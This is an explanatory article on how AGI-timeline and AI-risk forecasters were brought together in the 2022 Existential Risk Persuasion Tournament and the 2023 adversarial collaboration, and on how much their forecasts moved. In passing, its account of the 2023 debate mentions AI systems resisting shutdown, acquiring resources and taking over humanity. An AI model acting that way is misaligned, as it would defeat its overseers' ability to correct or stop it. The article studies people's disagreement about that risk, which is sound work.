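# Structured debates, adversarial collaborations and bets on AGI timelines

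## What the two sides dispute and how to measure a change of mind

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches humans across nearly all cognitive work. Short-timeline forecasters expect it within a few years, while long-timeline forecasters expect it to take decades, and both camps include people who have spent hundreds of hours on the question. Since about 2021, organizers have brought the camps together in forecasting tournaments, written dialogues, podcasts and public bets to learn why they disagree and whether argument brings their estimates closer. Some of the best-documented exchanges were mainly about the danger from AI, with the arrival date as one question among several.

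The case for short timelines rests largely on trends. In *Why there's so much disagreement about the timeline for advanced AI*, Hastings-Woodhouse points to the benchmarks that AI models have mastered one after another and the growing length of the software tasks they can finish. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, found in 2025 that this length was doubling every seven months. Hastings-Woodhouse gives a doubling time of four months for 2024–25, and at that pace AI could finish month-long tasks by 2027. Short-timeline forecasters add that AI may only need to master AI research, because automated researchers could then quickly solve the remaining problems.

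Long-timeline forecasters reply that benchmarks cover the work that is easiest to score, and that developing better algorithms may require ever more computing power for experiments. Many also cite Moravec's paradox, named after the computer scientist Hans Moravec, which holds that abstract reasoning is easier for machines than the perception and movement that any small child manages.

Both sides can use the same data to support their views. Ege Erdil, who had worked on forecasts at the research group Epoch AI, used the revenue of the chipmaker Nvidia in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (2025). He asked when it would reach $20 trillion a year, a rough estimate of what the world pays for work that people could do from home. That would take seven or eight years if revenue keeps growing by the same percentage, but centuries if it keeps growing by the same number of dollars, as it had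 since early 2023. Erdil chose a curve in between and got about 20 years. The revenue figures alone cannot settle which curve is right. *Why They Disagree* (2025), an analysis of arguments about AI risk on the Lex Fridman podcast, similarly found that the two sides differ mostly over causes and predictions, and much less over values. Evidence should therefore, in principle, be able to change their minds.

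### Forecasts and milestones

A timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated milestone. A careful timeline gives the probability that AI will reach the milestone by 2030, by 2040 and so on. The median is the year by which the forecaster thinks AI has a 50% chance of reaching the milestone.

A median is a convenient summary, but it doesn't show how widely a forecast is spread. In the 2025 essay, Erdil's median was 20 years away, though he gave a 30% chance of arrival within ten. His 2023 forecast was spread wider still, with a median about 40 years away, a one-in-three chance of more than 75 years and a one-in-five chance of more than 175. Some forecasters therefore publish several points on their probability distribution. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, the blogger Scott Alexander gives a 25% chance that the step from expert-level to superhuman AI takes less than one year,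 a 50% chance that it takes less than four and a 75% chance that it takes less than ten.

The two sides need to define the milestone as carefully as they state their numbers. OpenAI defines AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work", which leaves open how much work counts as "most" and what the system may cost to run. An operationalization closes such gaps with wording precise enough that people can later agree on whether, or when, the milestone was reached. In 2016 the grant-maker Open Philanthropy offered one that required a machine to match the median-skilled worker in 95% of the occupations on the US government's list, after at most six months of training and at no more than 10,000 times the human's cost. It added that someone worried about jobs might prefer 70% of occupations, twelve months of training and human cost. One forecaster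 can give very different dates for these two versions.

Remote work is the most common milestone in these exchanges. In *AI Timelines*, from November 2023, Habryka asked three forecasters when AI would be able to replace 99% of the jobs that people then did fully remotely. Daniel Kokotajlo, then at OpenAI, had a median of 4 years, Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy 13, and Erdil 40. Small differences in wording still matter. In *AGI is still 30 years away*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked about a "drop-in remote worker", and Erdil's colleague Tamay Besiroglu answered that the date depends on whether the system must do everything remote workers do or only most of it.

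Economic growth above 5% a year for a couple of years running is a harder test, because the economy has to respond to the technology. In early 2025, Erdil and Matthew Barnett, also at Epoch AI, compared their medians for it in *Disagreements on AGI Timelines*. Erdil's was about 35 years, against about 30 for remote work, and Barnett's was 10 to 15. Barnett also explained why a forecast date for growth can be well after the one for the capability behind it. He was only 70–80% sure that AI as good as humans at everything would push growth above 30% a year. At 75%, the chance of such growth reaches 50% only when the chance of the capability is two-thirds (0.75 × 0.67 ≈ 0.5). His median was 10 to 15 years or less for the capability and about 20 or slightly more for growth above 30%.

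A third, larger and vaguer milestone is the point at which humans are "no longer the main force in world events". In Cold Takes' *Most Important Century*, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, sees a good chance that this century's technology will lead to it. AI could take over all remote work and growth could double while people still ran governments and companies, so this milestone might come much later than the other two, or soon after them if events move fast. It is hard to bet on because no statistic would show that it had happened.

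A crux is a question whose answer would change a participant's forecast on the main dispute. People can argue for hours about a question that isn't a crux, because losing the point wouldn't change either person's forecast. One crux in Erdil's essay is whether AI could greatly speed up AI research through software alone, without many more chips and much more data. A superforecaster is a generalist with a record of high accuracy in forecasting tournaments on near-term events. People dispute whether that skill carries over to events decades away.

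### Adversarial collaboration

In an adversarial collaboration, opponents run a joint project and agree in advance what evidence would move them. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who named the method, traces it in *Adversarial Collaboration* to experiments with his wife, the psychologist Anne Treisman, when they disagreed about the role of attention in a visual effect. Kahneman would design a test that Treisman accepted as fair, and the result would go against her. Within minutes she would find a reason why it fitted her theory after all. When she designed the test, he did the same. People reasoning forward from their theory rarely spot the small extra assumption that could rescue it, but once they know the result, they can easily work backward to that assumption. Kahneman called this the "15 IQ point benefit".

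*Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* (Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman, 2001), which set out the method of adversarial collaboration, shows the same stubbornness under controlled conditions. Many people think Linda, an outspoken former student activist, is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. This is an error, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Ralph Hertwig thought the error would disappear if researchers asked, in unambiguous words, how many of 100 such women fit each description. Kahneman expected it to persist with one of Hertwig's two phrasings. Barbara Mellers, the neutral arbiter, collected the data, and the error appeared with both. Hertwig then asked for a second experiment without an unrelated extra item, and the error disappeared with his phrasings. Kahneman asked for a third with several extra items, the error returned,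 and neither man gave up his position.

The three authors did not count this as failure, because they judged such a project by whether it yields surprising results and testable new hypotheses. Under their protocol, each side says beforehand which results would change its mind, and the arbiter writes the answers down. Both sides also accept from the start that the first study will be inconclusive. The method was older than they thought. *Erratum* (2001), a correction in the same journal, acknowledged that Gary Latham, Miriam Erez and Edwin Locke had used a similar one in 1988.

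Kahneman came to believe that "people simply don't change their minds about anything that matters", and valued the method mainly as a replacement for hostile exchanges in journals. In June 2026, however, Mellers, Yuan and colleagues reported in *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience* that two camps of psychologists grew closer in their confidence about key hypotheses after seeing the results of joint experiments. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting, co-authored both this paper and the earlier study behind the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, which helped bring the method to AI.

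Disputes about AI forecasts are harder to settle by experiment than the Linda problem was. The forum post *There should be a public adversarial collaboration on AI x-risk* (existential risk) warned that the arguments might rely too heavily on thought experiments to be resolved. No quick experiment can test whether AGI will arrive by 2040, so participants can only name earlier events that would shift their views and wait to see whether those events happen.

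### Three ways to measure movement

Suppose two forecasters, Vera and Tom, give their median dates for the same AGI milestone in 2023 and again in 2025. Vera's date moves from 2063 to 2055, while Tom's stays at 2027.

| | Vera | Tom |
|---|---|---|
| Date given in 2023 | 2063 | 2027 |
| Date given in 2025 | 2055 | 2027 |
| Change in date | 8 years earlier | none |
| Years remaining, 2023 | 40 | 4 |
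| Years remaining, 2025 | 30 | 2 |

Only Vera's predicted date changed, but both had fewer years left to wait. Vera's wait fell by ten years, or a quarter, and Tom's fell by two years, or half. The gap between their dates narrowed from 36 years to 28, entirely because Vera's date changed.

The gap can also be measured as a ratio, which reverses the verdict. Vera's wait was 10 times Tom's in 2023 and 15 times Tom's in 2025, so by this measure they moved apart. Forecasters do use ratios, as when Erdil and Barnett put the difference between their own timelines at a factor of about three. But a ratio grows as the nearer date approaches, even if nobody changes their forecast. If Vera had stuck to 2063, the ratio would have reached 19 in 2025.

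An unchanged date can also hide a change of mind. Suppose that in 2023 Tom's median was 2027 and he put 20% on arrival before 2025. If AGI hasn't arrived by 2025, 80% of his original probability is left. Half of that is 40%, so his new median should be the date when his old curve reached 60%, which is later than 2027. If he still says 2027, something he saw in those two years must have made him more bullish. The forecast date and the time remaining can also move in opposite directions. A reader who returned to the 2023 dialogue more than a year later thought that Kokotajlo's date had moved later, but by less than the time that had passed, so he now expected a shorter wait for AGI.

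Within an exchange that lasts an afternoon, a forecast date and the years remaining until it change by the same amount. Over several years, the years remaining shrink even if the date stays the same. The change in date is then the better guide to whether someone revised a forecast, while the years remaining show how soon that person expects the milestone. Both measures assume a fixed milestone, which published records often lack. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists a Kokotajlo median of 2030 from November 2020 and 2027 from November 2023, but the earlier forecast was for a "point of no return" and the later one was for the automation of remote jobs.

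Some exchanges asked for the probability of an event instead of a date. Changes in these probabilities are often more informative when measured in odds than in percentage points. Odds compare the chance that something happens with the chance that it does not, so 25% is odds of 1 to 3, and someone who believes that figure would expect to break even by risking $1 to win $3. A move from 1% to 2% roughly doubles the odds, while a move from 50% to 51% raises them by only 4%.

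### What each format can show

- A forecasting tournament puts the same questions to many people, which gives comparable numbers for whole groups. It cannot score answers about 2050 until 2050.
- An adversarial collaboration digs for cruxes and records forecasts before and after. With a couple of dozen participants, it says little about anyone else.
- Written dialogues preserve the reasoning, objections included, but participants often give their numbers only once, at the start.
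- Podcasts bring out intuitions that people would not put in a paper. Definitions tend to slip as the talk goes on.
- A bet shows that two people will back opposite sides of one precise question with money. It leaves the rest of their probability curves unknown.
- A panel that answers the same questions year after year, without debating, shows how far opinion drifts as AI advances. It cannot show what argument would have added.

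## The 2022 tournament that rewarded forecasters for persuading each other

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). It put superforecasters and subject experts on the same teams and paid them for being accurate and persuasive. The tournament focused on catastrophes from nuclear war, pandemics, climate change and AI, so only a handful of questions were about when AI would reach some level of ability. The answers still matter here because nobody had paid superforecasters to forecast AI timelines before.

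Of the 169 participants, 89 were superforecasters and 80 were experts. Hadshar (2023), in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, a post written jointly with FRI, reverses the two numbers. That can't be right, since 88 superforecasters answered the question about extinction from AI. In the recruitment notice, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament* (2022), the organizers offered $2,000 to $10,000 for at least three hours a week over 12 to 16 weeks. About 500 people applied, and research assistants judged who counted as an expert. Ezra Karger, FRI's research director, called the resulting group a convenience sample in Rodriguez and Harris's interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (2024).

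### Four stages and three kinds of payment

Participants first made their forecasts alone. They then revised them in teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. In the third stage, the organizers combined these into mixed teams. In the fourth, each team read what other teams had concluded and could revise once more. Participants wrote down their reasons at every stage, producing more than five million words in total.

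For questions that would be answered by 2030, FRI held money in escrow and promised bonuses under a proper scoring rule, which gives forecasters their best expected score when they report what they believe. Under one common rule, the penalty is the square of the forecaster's error. Someone who believes an event has a 20% chance then expects a penalty of 0.16 for saying 20% and 0.20 for saying 0%.

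A bonus payable in 2100 would motivate nobody, so FRI used reciprocal scoring for the long-range questions. Participants also predicted what the superforecasters and the experts would say, and earned more the closer they came. Karger and colleagues had tried this on 1,500 members of the public with short-run questions. People paid to match superforecasters did about as well as people paid to match the truth, and both groups beat people paid for neither. It is unknown whether this result holds for events 80 years away. In any case, the long-range figures that FRI mainly reports are the participants' own beliefs, which they were not paid for.

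Persuasion had its own prizes. Teammates voted on whose comments and explanations had been most useful, and FRI paid the winners in cash.

### When the two groups expected advanced AI

| Question | Superforecasters (median) | AI experts (median) |
|---|---|---|
| First AI gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 2035 | 2030 |
| AI has written three New York Times bestsellers | 2050 | 2038 |
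| "Advanced AI" exists | 2060 | 2046 |
| Nick Bostrom affirms that AGI exists, by 2030 | 1% | 9% |
| The same, by 2050 | 20.5% | 46% |
| The same, by 2100 | 74.8% | 87% |
| World economy grows more than 15% in a year, by 2100 | 2.75% | 25% |

"Advanced AI" meant a single system that could do four things: pass a two-hour Turing test against judges trying to expose it, answer questions well across many fields, solve programming problems like those in job interviews, and learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge from at most 100 hours of play. The AGI question depended on a statement from Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for his work on superintelligence. If he said nothing clear, a panel would guess what he would say.

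Both groups expected advanced AI within the century, and their medians were 14 years apart, but they differed ninefold on economic growth. Karger took this to mean that the groups disagreed more about how fast the economy would absorb AI than about what AI would be able to do. The evidence for that is thin because the 25% came from five AI experts. When FRI repeated the growth question in a survey of participants after the tournament, 23 AI experts answered and their median was 5%, close to the superforecasters' 3%. The AI experts' figures for Bostrom also came from five people, and the date of 2046 came from nine.

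That survey, which ran from November 2022 to February 2023, also showed how much the superforecasters' timelines depended on wording. They gave a 13% chance of AGI by 2070, where AGI meant cheap AI that could fully replace human labor, or an equally deep transformation. In the tournament, they had given Bostrom's AGI a 20.5% chance by 2050. They put the chance of 15% growth at 3.8% by 2070 but 3% by 2100, which is inconsistent because anything that happens by 2070 has also happened by 2100. About 26% of them thought AGI by 2070 was at least as likely as not, but about 38% agreed that it would arrive within 50 years. The superforecasters' 2060 date for AGI is their answer to the easiest version of the question.

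Even that was late by the standards of the time. When the tournament closed, a month before ChatGPT came out, the forecasting site Metaculus had a median of 2028 for an easier version of much the same system and 2040 for a harder one. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* shows part of the reason by putting the tournament's forecasts into a model built by Epoch AI. The model's median date for transformative AI, meaning AI with very large effects on the economy or on research, was 2036 with Epoch's own assumptions, 2052 with the experts' forecasts and 2065 with the superforecasters'. Epoch assumed that spending on the largest training runs would grow by 34% to 91% a year, while the superforecasters expected 6% to 11% and the experts 6% to 20%. Both groups also expected algorithms to improve more slowly than Epoch did.

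In their written arguments, participants disagreed mainly about how much weight to give recent progress. Those with short timelines pointed to the latest language and image models and to the chance that bigger models would keep getting better. The others cited about 75 years of optimistic predictions about AI and thought new breakthroughs would be necessary. One team conceded in its summary that most of its members "might drastically underestimate the near-future advances of AI".

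### How little the forecasts moved

The two groups' final median forecasts on AI risk were far apart, according to Hadshar's companion post on the subject. Catastrophe meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction meant a human population below 5,000.

| Outcome caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
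| Catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

Before any discussion, the median forecast for extinction by 2100 was 0.5% among superforecasters and 6% among experts. The gap fell from 5.5 percentage points to about 2.6, but the experts' figure was still eight times the superforecasters', down from twelve. The gap narrowed only because the experts lowered their forecasts, as the superforecasters moved slightly further away from them. Karger was reluctant to attribute even this narrowing to persuasion. News about AI safety may have reassured the experts during those months, and the statistical test behind the result assumed that people who had spent months talking to each other had made independent forecasts.

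Timelines have no comparable before-and-after record, because too few people gave both an early and a late forecast on the 45 questions that were not about catastrophe itself. Hadshar does report the spread within each group. For the date of advanced AI, the standard deviation fell by 38% among superforecasters and rose by 35% among AI experts. For Bostrom's AGI, it fell by 42% among superforecasters and rose by 207% among the experts. With so few experts, one or two people could account for these increases. Discussion seems to have brought the superforecasters closer to agreement.

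During the discussions, the experts cut their estimate of the cost of the largest AI experiment from $10 billion to $180 million, probably moving in the wrong direction. Their final forecast for 2024 was about $65 million, and the superforecasters' was $35 million. By September 2024, Karger thought both were too low.

Different timelines explain only part of the dispute about risk. In the survey after the tournament, superforecasters raised their estimates of the chance of human extinction by 2100 from 0.225% to 1% when told to assume AGI by 2070, and AI experts raised theirs from 2% to 6%. With that shared assumption, the experts' estimate was still six times the superforecasters', down from about nine times.

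The organizers wrote in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023) that "few minds were changed", even among the most active participants. To explain this, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) argued in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that people who weighed the evidence impartially should have changed their minds, but that people tend to look for confirmation when no result will prove them wrong. They noted that the participants most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future, and overestimated how worried others were.

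The first of those observations is weak support, because someone who expects AI to improve exponentially should also disagree with a sceptic only a little about the next two years but a great deal about the next fifty. Karger made nearly the same point to Rodriguez and Harris when he said that it's hard to tell near the start of a curve whether it is flat or exponential.

### Complaints from participants and readers

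Peter McCluskey, who took part as a superforecaster, wrote the most detailed critique, *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2023). McCluskey saw only a fraction of the participants but noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning. Many superforecasters saw recent AI progress as another round of hype. McCluskey had half forgotten that smart people believed this and had no answer ready. McCluskey's one clear success was with someone who couldn't see how an AI could understand causality. After McCluskey pointed this person to the work of Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed a mathematics of cause and effect, the problem seemed solvable. Similar doubts presumably influenced other people's forecasts, but nobody addressed them.

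Participants had little time to persuade each other, because there were 59 questions and the organizers asked each person to concentrate on at least 15. McCluskey would have dropped most of these in favor of a few cruxes, such as how suddenly AI would go from human to superhuman ability. The persuasion stages lasted nearly three months, but McCluskey says the useful discussion was mostly over in two weeks. Superforecasters also outnumbered AI experts by about three to one on the extinction question, which may have put mild pressure on the experts to lower their estimates. Reciprocal scoring could have added to that pressure, since it rewards people for guessing the common view.

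Damien Laird, another participant, doubted that people could discuss such complicated subjects well in comment threads, where a reply might come days later, and kept wanting to set up calls instead. Someone else, whose team was a dozen mostly anonymous usernames, recalled waiting more than a week for feedback, by which time they had forgotten their original reasoning. But one expert replied to McCluskey's post that quite a few people had raised their risk estimates after hearing considerations new to them.

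Readers of FRI's announcement also raised problems. One cited dropout rates of 19% for superforecasters and 51% for experts, and suspected that the experts who stayed were unusually open to strange ideas. Another quoted FRI's finding that 42% of the experts had been to a meetup for effective altruism, a movement in which concern about AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. A third pointed out that several of the forecasters Scott Alexander had singled out for strong results in his 2023 contest, including Metaculus and the forecasting group Samotsvety, gave higher estimates of AI risk than the average superforecaster. The reader admitted that this was a tiny sample.

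The very small probabilities, 0.38% and 3%, may also partly reflect how FRI asked the question. FRI asked members of the public about extinction from AI by 2100, and their median was 2%. It then showed them the odds of some rare events, such as death by lightning, and the median dropped to one in 30 million. As of 2024, FRI had not tried this on the experts or the superforecasters. Forecasts of dates are less susceptible to this effect.

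Karger accepted much of this criticism. Karger agreed that the dropouts were a big problem for measuring changes of mind, though less so for the final medians, and that a future tournament should have fewer questions, more structured debate and a better-defined pool of experts. Karger was less willing to accept the complaint about weak engagement, because critics of any such study can say that the participants should have tried harder. FRI nevertheless made weak engagement the first hypothesis of its 2023 follow-up, which covered only AI and gave participants far more time on it.

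### The 2025 scoring

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's questions had answers, out of 172 by the Forecasting Research Institute's (FRI) count, which apparently treats each target date as a separate question. In FRI's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025), the organizers compared the two groups' forecasts of four AI results. Three were benchmark scores: MATH, a set of competition problems; MMLU, an exam across dozens of subjects; and QuALITY, a test of reading long texts. The fourth, gold at the Mathematical Olympiad, was also the subject of a public bet.

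| What happened | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, ten years before the superforecasters' median forecast and five years before the experts'.

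The experts gave the Olympiad result 3.7 times the probability that the superforecasters did. An observer who had trusted the two groups equally should therefore favor the experts by roughly 3.7 to 1, or about 79% to 21%. Multiplying the ratios for all four results would give 65 to 1, but that would be valid only if the results were independent. They were not, because the same general advance in language models was behind all of them, so it is fairer to count them as one large surprise about AI than as four separate ones.

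Across all subjects, however, FRI found the two groups about equally accurate in its full report, *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. The experts had also expected faster progress than the superforecasters in climate technology, and there they were further off. Their median forecast for carbon dioxide captured from the air in 2024 was 0.60 million tonnes and the superforecasters' was 0.32 million, while the true figure was 0.01 million. Some of the experts' advantage on AI may therefore reflect a general tendency to expect fast technological progress. Individual forecasters in both groups also failed to beat two simple formulas, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend.

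Accuracy on the resolved questions had almost no correlation with beliefs about risk in 2100, so the scores can't show whose long-run view is sounder. They are somewhat more informative about timelines, because forecasters who were ten years off on an event three years away have given reason to doubt their longer-range dates, such as 2060. But winning a gold medal in mathematics is far short of replacing human labor, and the scoring didn't test forecasts of that further step. The next questions resolve in 2030, including one on whether Bostrom has affirmed that AGI exists.

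## The 2023 adversarial collaboration: how it ran and how far forecasts moved

Critics of the 2022 tournament complained that its experts knew too little about AI and that participants hadn't argued long enough to change each other's minds. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) designed a follow-up partly to test those complaints. In April and May 2023 it brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about the danger from AI, gave them eight weeks and a team of moderators, and asked them to work out why they disagreed. FRI released the results in March 2024 in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues.

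The headline question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as human extinction or a collapse that, for at least a million years, kept the world economy below $1 trillion a year or the population below one million. FRI tracked changes in each participant's probability for that event, not in when they expected AGI. The project is still relevant to timelines because the speed of AI progress was one of the main things the two sides argued about.

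### How FRI picked the two sides

The 11 "skeptics" were nine superforecasters and two domain experts from the 2022 tournament, where each had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1%. FRI's staff or other participants had noticed their careful written reasoning and willingness to cooperate.

"Skeptic" is a relative label. Gus, one of the skeptics (all the names are aliases), wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". Blake, another skeptic, thought governments should respond the same way to a 1% chance that 60% of humanity would die as to a 25% chance, because both are far too high.

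The 11 "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew AI well. FRI expected each to put the chance of catastrophe above 10%. It first recruited from names suggested by staff at Open Philanthropy, which also paid for the project, and then searched more widely, including at Epoch AI and the think tank Rethink Priorities. Several participants had good public records on short-run forecasts. This selection largely addressed the complaint that the experts of 2022 could not make a proper case for AI risk.

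They also made agreement less likely. The skeptics had already spent months in a tournament where people made the case for AI risk, and they still thought extinction very unlikely, so FRI had in effect selected people whom that case doesn't persuade. It left out people with forecasts between about 1% and 10%, who might have been easier to persuade. As a result, the concerned group's median forecast for extinction started at 250 times the skeptics', whereas in 2022 the experts' median had been about eight times the superforecasters'.

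Nearly all the skeptics were generalist forecasters, and all the concerned participants were domain experts. The project therefore can't show whether the concerned group would have listened more to machine-learning researchers who doubt that AI is dangerous.

### Eight weeks of calls and threads

FRI asked participants to work three to ten hours a week and paid them by the hour for up to ten. The median skeptic worked 80 hours, close to the paid maximum, and the median concerned participant worked 31.

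Part of the difference came from extra work that FRI gave the skeptics. It asked them to read Karnofsky's *Most Important Century* series and other material that Open Philanthropy staff recommended. Most of them also attended three one-hour question sessions with specialists in AI risk from DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and the UK government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. FRI does not describe giving the concerned group similar readings or sessions on the skeptics' arguments. The skeptics also chose to spend longer on their forecasts and explanations.

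The project was therefore a much better test of whether skeptics would change their minds after studying the arguments for AI risk than of the reverse. Someone who spent the suggested time on every forecast and joined a call every two weeks would have used about 13 of the 31 hours, leaving only a little over two hours a week for reading, writing and replying to opponents.

In each call, a skeptic and a concerned participant summarized each other's views, then looked for possible cruxes together. FRI moderated about 35 of these one-hour conversations, and a few pairs talked without a moderator. Each person probably met about four of the 11 people on the other side.

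Most of the discussion took place on a private forum. Moderators opened threads on the main disagreements and stepped in a few times when the tone became combative. Participants and staff proposed about 250 possible cruxes, and participants made forecasts on the most promising ones.

In one of the published threads, Kim, a skeptic, raised a question central to the dispute over timelines: whether AGI, once it existed, would greatly speed up further progress. Kim noted that many technologies help to improve themselves without causing explosive growth. Books spread the knowledge that made printing easier, and computer chips help engineers design better chips. The outcome depends on the strength of the feedback. If a 10% improvement leads to a further 5%, then another 2.5%, and so on, the total gain levels off at about 20%. If each improvement leads to a larger one, growth accelerates.

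Kim also doubted that a shortage of clever people was holding AI research back. The leading AI companies had a few hundred of them, out of millions in the world, and could have hired a thousand times as many if it had been worth the money. An AI researcher that cost about as much as a human one might therefore change little, though Kim accepted that this argument would not apply to a cheaper one.

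Xander, from the concerned group, replied that the number of people inventing things had been the main limit on growth for most of history. A larger population produced more technology and more resources, which supported an even larger population. That loop weakened in the 1960s, when population stopped growing in step with the economy. Xander expected AI workers to restart the loop and make it much faster, since a company can build a data center in far less time than the 20 years or so between human generations.

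Much of this disagreement is about how much AI researchers would cost compared with human ones, a factual question whose answer nobody could look up in 2023.

In another thread, FRI's moderators did much of the arguing themselves. One suggested to Blake that an AI trying to maximize something would be in a hurry, because the universe is expanding and more of its resources move out of reach every year. Blake replied that a being with a superintelligent understanding of the world was unlikely to roam the universe like "some digital T-Rex" in search of resources. The moderator admitted being unsure of the argument and was using it to draw out Blake's reasons, which it did. But a moderator who argues this way is less neutral than the arbiter in Kahneman's method.

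### The small change in the forecasts

| Chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Skeptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Median at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Median at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Mean at the start | 0.54% | 28.4% |
| Mean at the end | 0.46% | 23.8% |
| Range at the start | 0.0000001% to 3% | 4% to 65% |
| Range at the end | 0.0001% to 2% | 2.4% to 55% |
| Participants who raised their forecast | 5, and 1 who corrected a typing error | 0 |
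| Participants who lowered it | 4 | 6 |

The gap between the medians shrank from 24.9 percentage points to 19.9, almost entirely because the concerned group's median fell. The two groups' movements look more alike when measured in odds. The concerned group's odds fell by a quarter, from 1:3 to 1:4, while the skeptics' rose by a fifth, from about 1:1,000 to 1:830. The concerned group's odds were about 330 times the skeptics' at the start and about 200 times at the end.

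The skeptics' median forecast rose, but their mean fell because a few high forecasts dominate the mean and the highest one dropped from 3% to 2%. Four skeptics became less worried over the eight weeks, despite hearing specialists argue for greater concern.

To check whether the two sides disagreed only about whether a few people would survive, FRI asked for the probability that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. The skeptics' median was 1% and the concerned group's was 32%. The skeptics considered mass death much more likely than extinction or permanent collapse, but the concerned group's median was still 32 times theirs.

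### How much of the change came from debate

GPT-4 had just become available when the project began, and governments and the public were starting to respond to it. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts cited those responses. One went from 60% to 30%, partly because public opinion had shifted and most leading figures in AI had signed a statement about the danger. Another went from 25% to 20% because important people were taking the risk more seriously than expected. The third went from 21% to 18% after thinking harder about regulation and concluding that at least the EU and the US were fairly likely to pass rules that reduced the risk.

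Of the other three, one cited a better understanding of how often other species died out after humans appeared, one had moved some probability from existential catastrophe to an AI takeover that stops short of it, and one gave no explanation. Of the six changes, the one about other species looks most like the effect of an argument, although the participant could have come across the point elsewhere.

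FRI could have estimated how much of the change came from the news if it had included a control group of similar people who gave forecasts in April and again at the end of May without a debate. Without one, the fall from 25% to 20% is an upper limit on the effect of the skeptics' arguments only if nothing else raised the concerned group's forecasts, and the release of a much more capable model could easily have raised them.

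The sample is also tiny. The median of 11 forecasts is the sixth-highest, so one person near the middle can shift it. The participant who lowered their forecast from 25% to 20% because of the political response matched the group's median before and after.

Small shifts are common in this kind of project. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked scholars whether their own adversarial collaborations had changed anyone's beliefs. About 34% reported a change, 24% reported none and 41% said it was complicated. One scholar said the joint studies had shown when each side's intuition holds. FRI's participants had no joint studies to look at. Fifteen of the 22 changed their forecasts for reasons other than fixing a typing error, and 11 of those moved toward the other side, but most changes were too small to matter to the dispute.

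### Whether the two sides understood each other

People who misunderstand each other's arguments have little reason to change their forecasts, so FRI looked for signs of misunderstanding. After the project, it asked every participant for the three best arguments on each side. It then compared the arguments each group gave for its own side with those the other group gave for that side.

The two versions had a lot in common. Both groups wrote on the skeptics' behalf that many things would have to go wrong together, that killing everyone is hard, that the case for danger rests mostly on theory, and that people have a good chance of keeping AI under control. For the concerned side, both wrote that recent progress has been fast, that historical averages are a weak guide to something new, that it is difficult to give AI the goals its makers intend, and that commercial pressure encourages carelessness.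 Both also mentioned instrumental convergence, the idea that acquiring resources and avoiding shutdown would help an AI achieve almost any goal. Blake also captured the concerned side's tone, complaining in its voice of the skeptics' "smug dismissiveness".

One argument on the skeptics' own list is that 2100 is too soon for AI capable of causing extinction, even if such AI comes eventually. That argument is missing from FRI's list of what the concerned group attributed to the skeptics, though some concerned participants came close to it. Zoe wrote that turning AI into products and fitting it into the economy is much harder than building demonstrations, and Quentin found the delay this could cause the most interesting point the skeptics had made.

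The skeptics, in turn, did not list the concerned group's claim that survival would require many things to go right. The survey asked for only three arguments, so neither omission proves that anyone failed to understand the other side.

The test was fairly easy to pass. Participants wrote a phrase or two for each argument, and FRI's own researchers judged whether the lists matched. A harder version would have mixed genuine arguments with opponents' imitations and asked each side to tell them apart. During the project, FRI asked participants how satisfied they were with the other group, but not whether they felt understood. Seven of the 11 skeptics were satisfied or very satisfied and one was dissatisfied, while six of the concerned participants were satisfied and three were not. People can be satisfied with courteous opponents who misunderstand them, and some participants did say that the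 other side misunderstood them or had its facts wrong.

Rosenberg and colleagues call their evidence that misunderstanding and weak engagement don't explain the disagreement "moderate" in their summary and "strong" in their conclusion. "Moderate" seems right. They showed that the skeptics had encountered the main arguments for AI risk and could repeat them, which answers the most common objection to the 2022 result. But they acknowledge that there may be a deeper kind of understanding that takes longer to reach.

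### What the organizers concluded

Rosenberg and colleagues largely ruled out poor engagement, then considered three other explanations for the disagreement. Different expectations about the years up to 2030 explained little, since even one of the best cruxes would close only about 5% of the gap. Different expectations about the longer run mattered more. Both groups thought AI would probably outperform people at most cognitive work by 2100, but the skeptics thought AI would take far longer to become powerful enough to displace humanity. Over the next thousand years, the two groups' estimates of the chance of a very bad outcome were fairly close.

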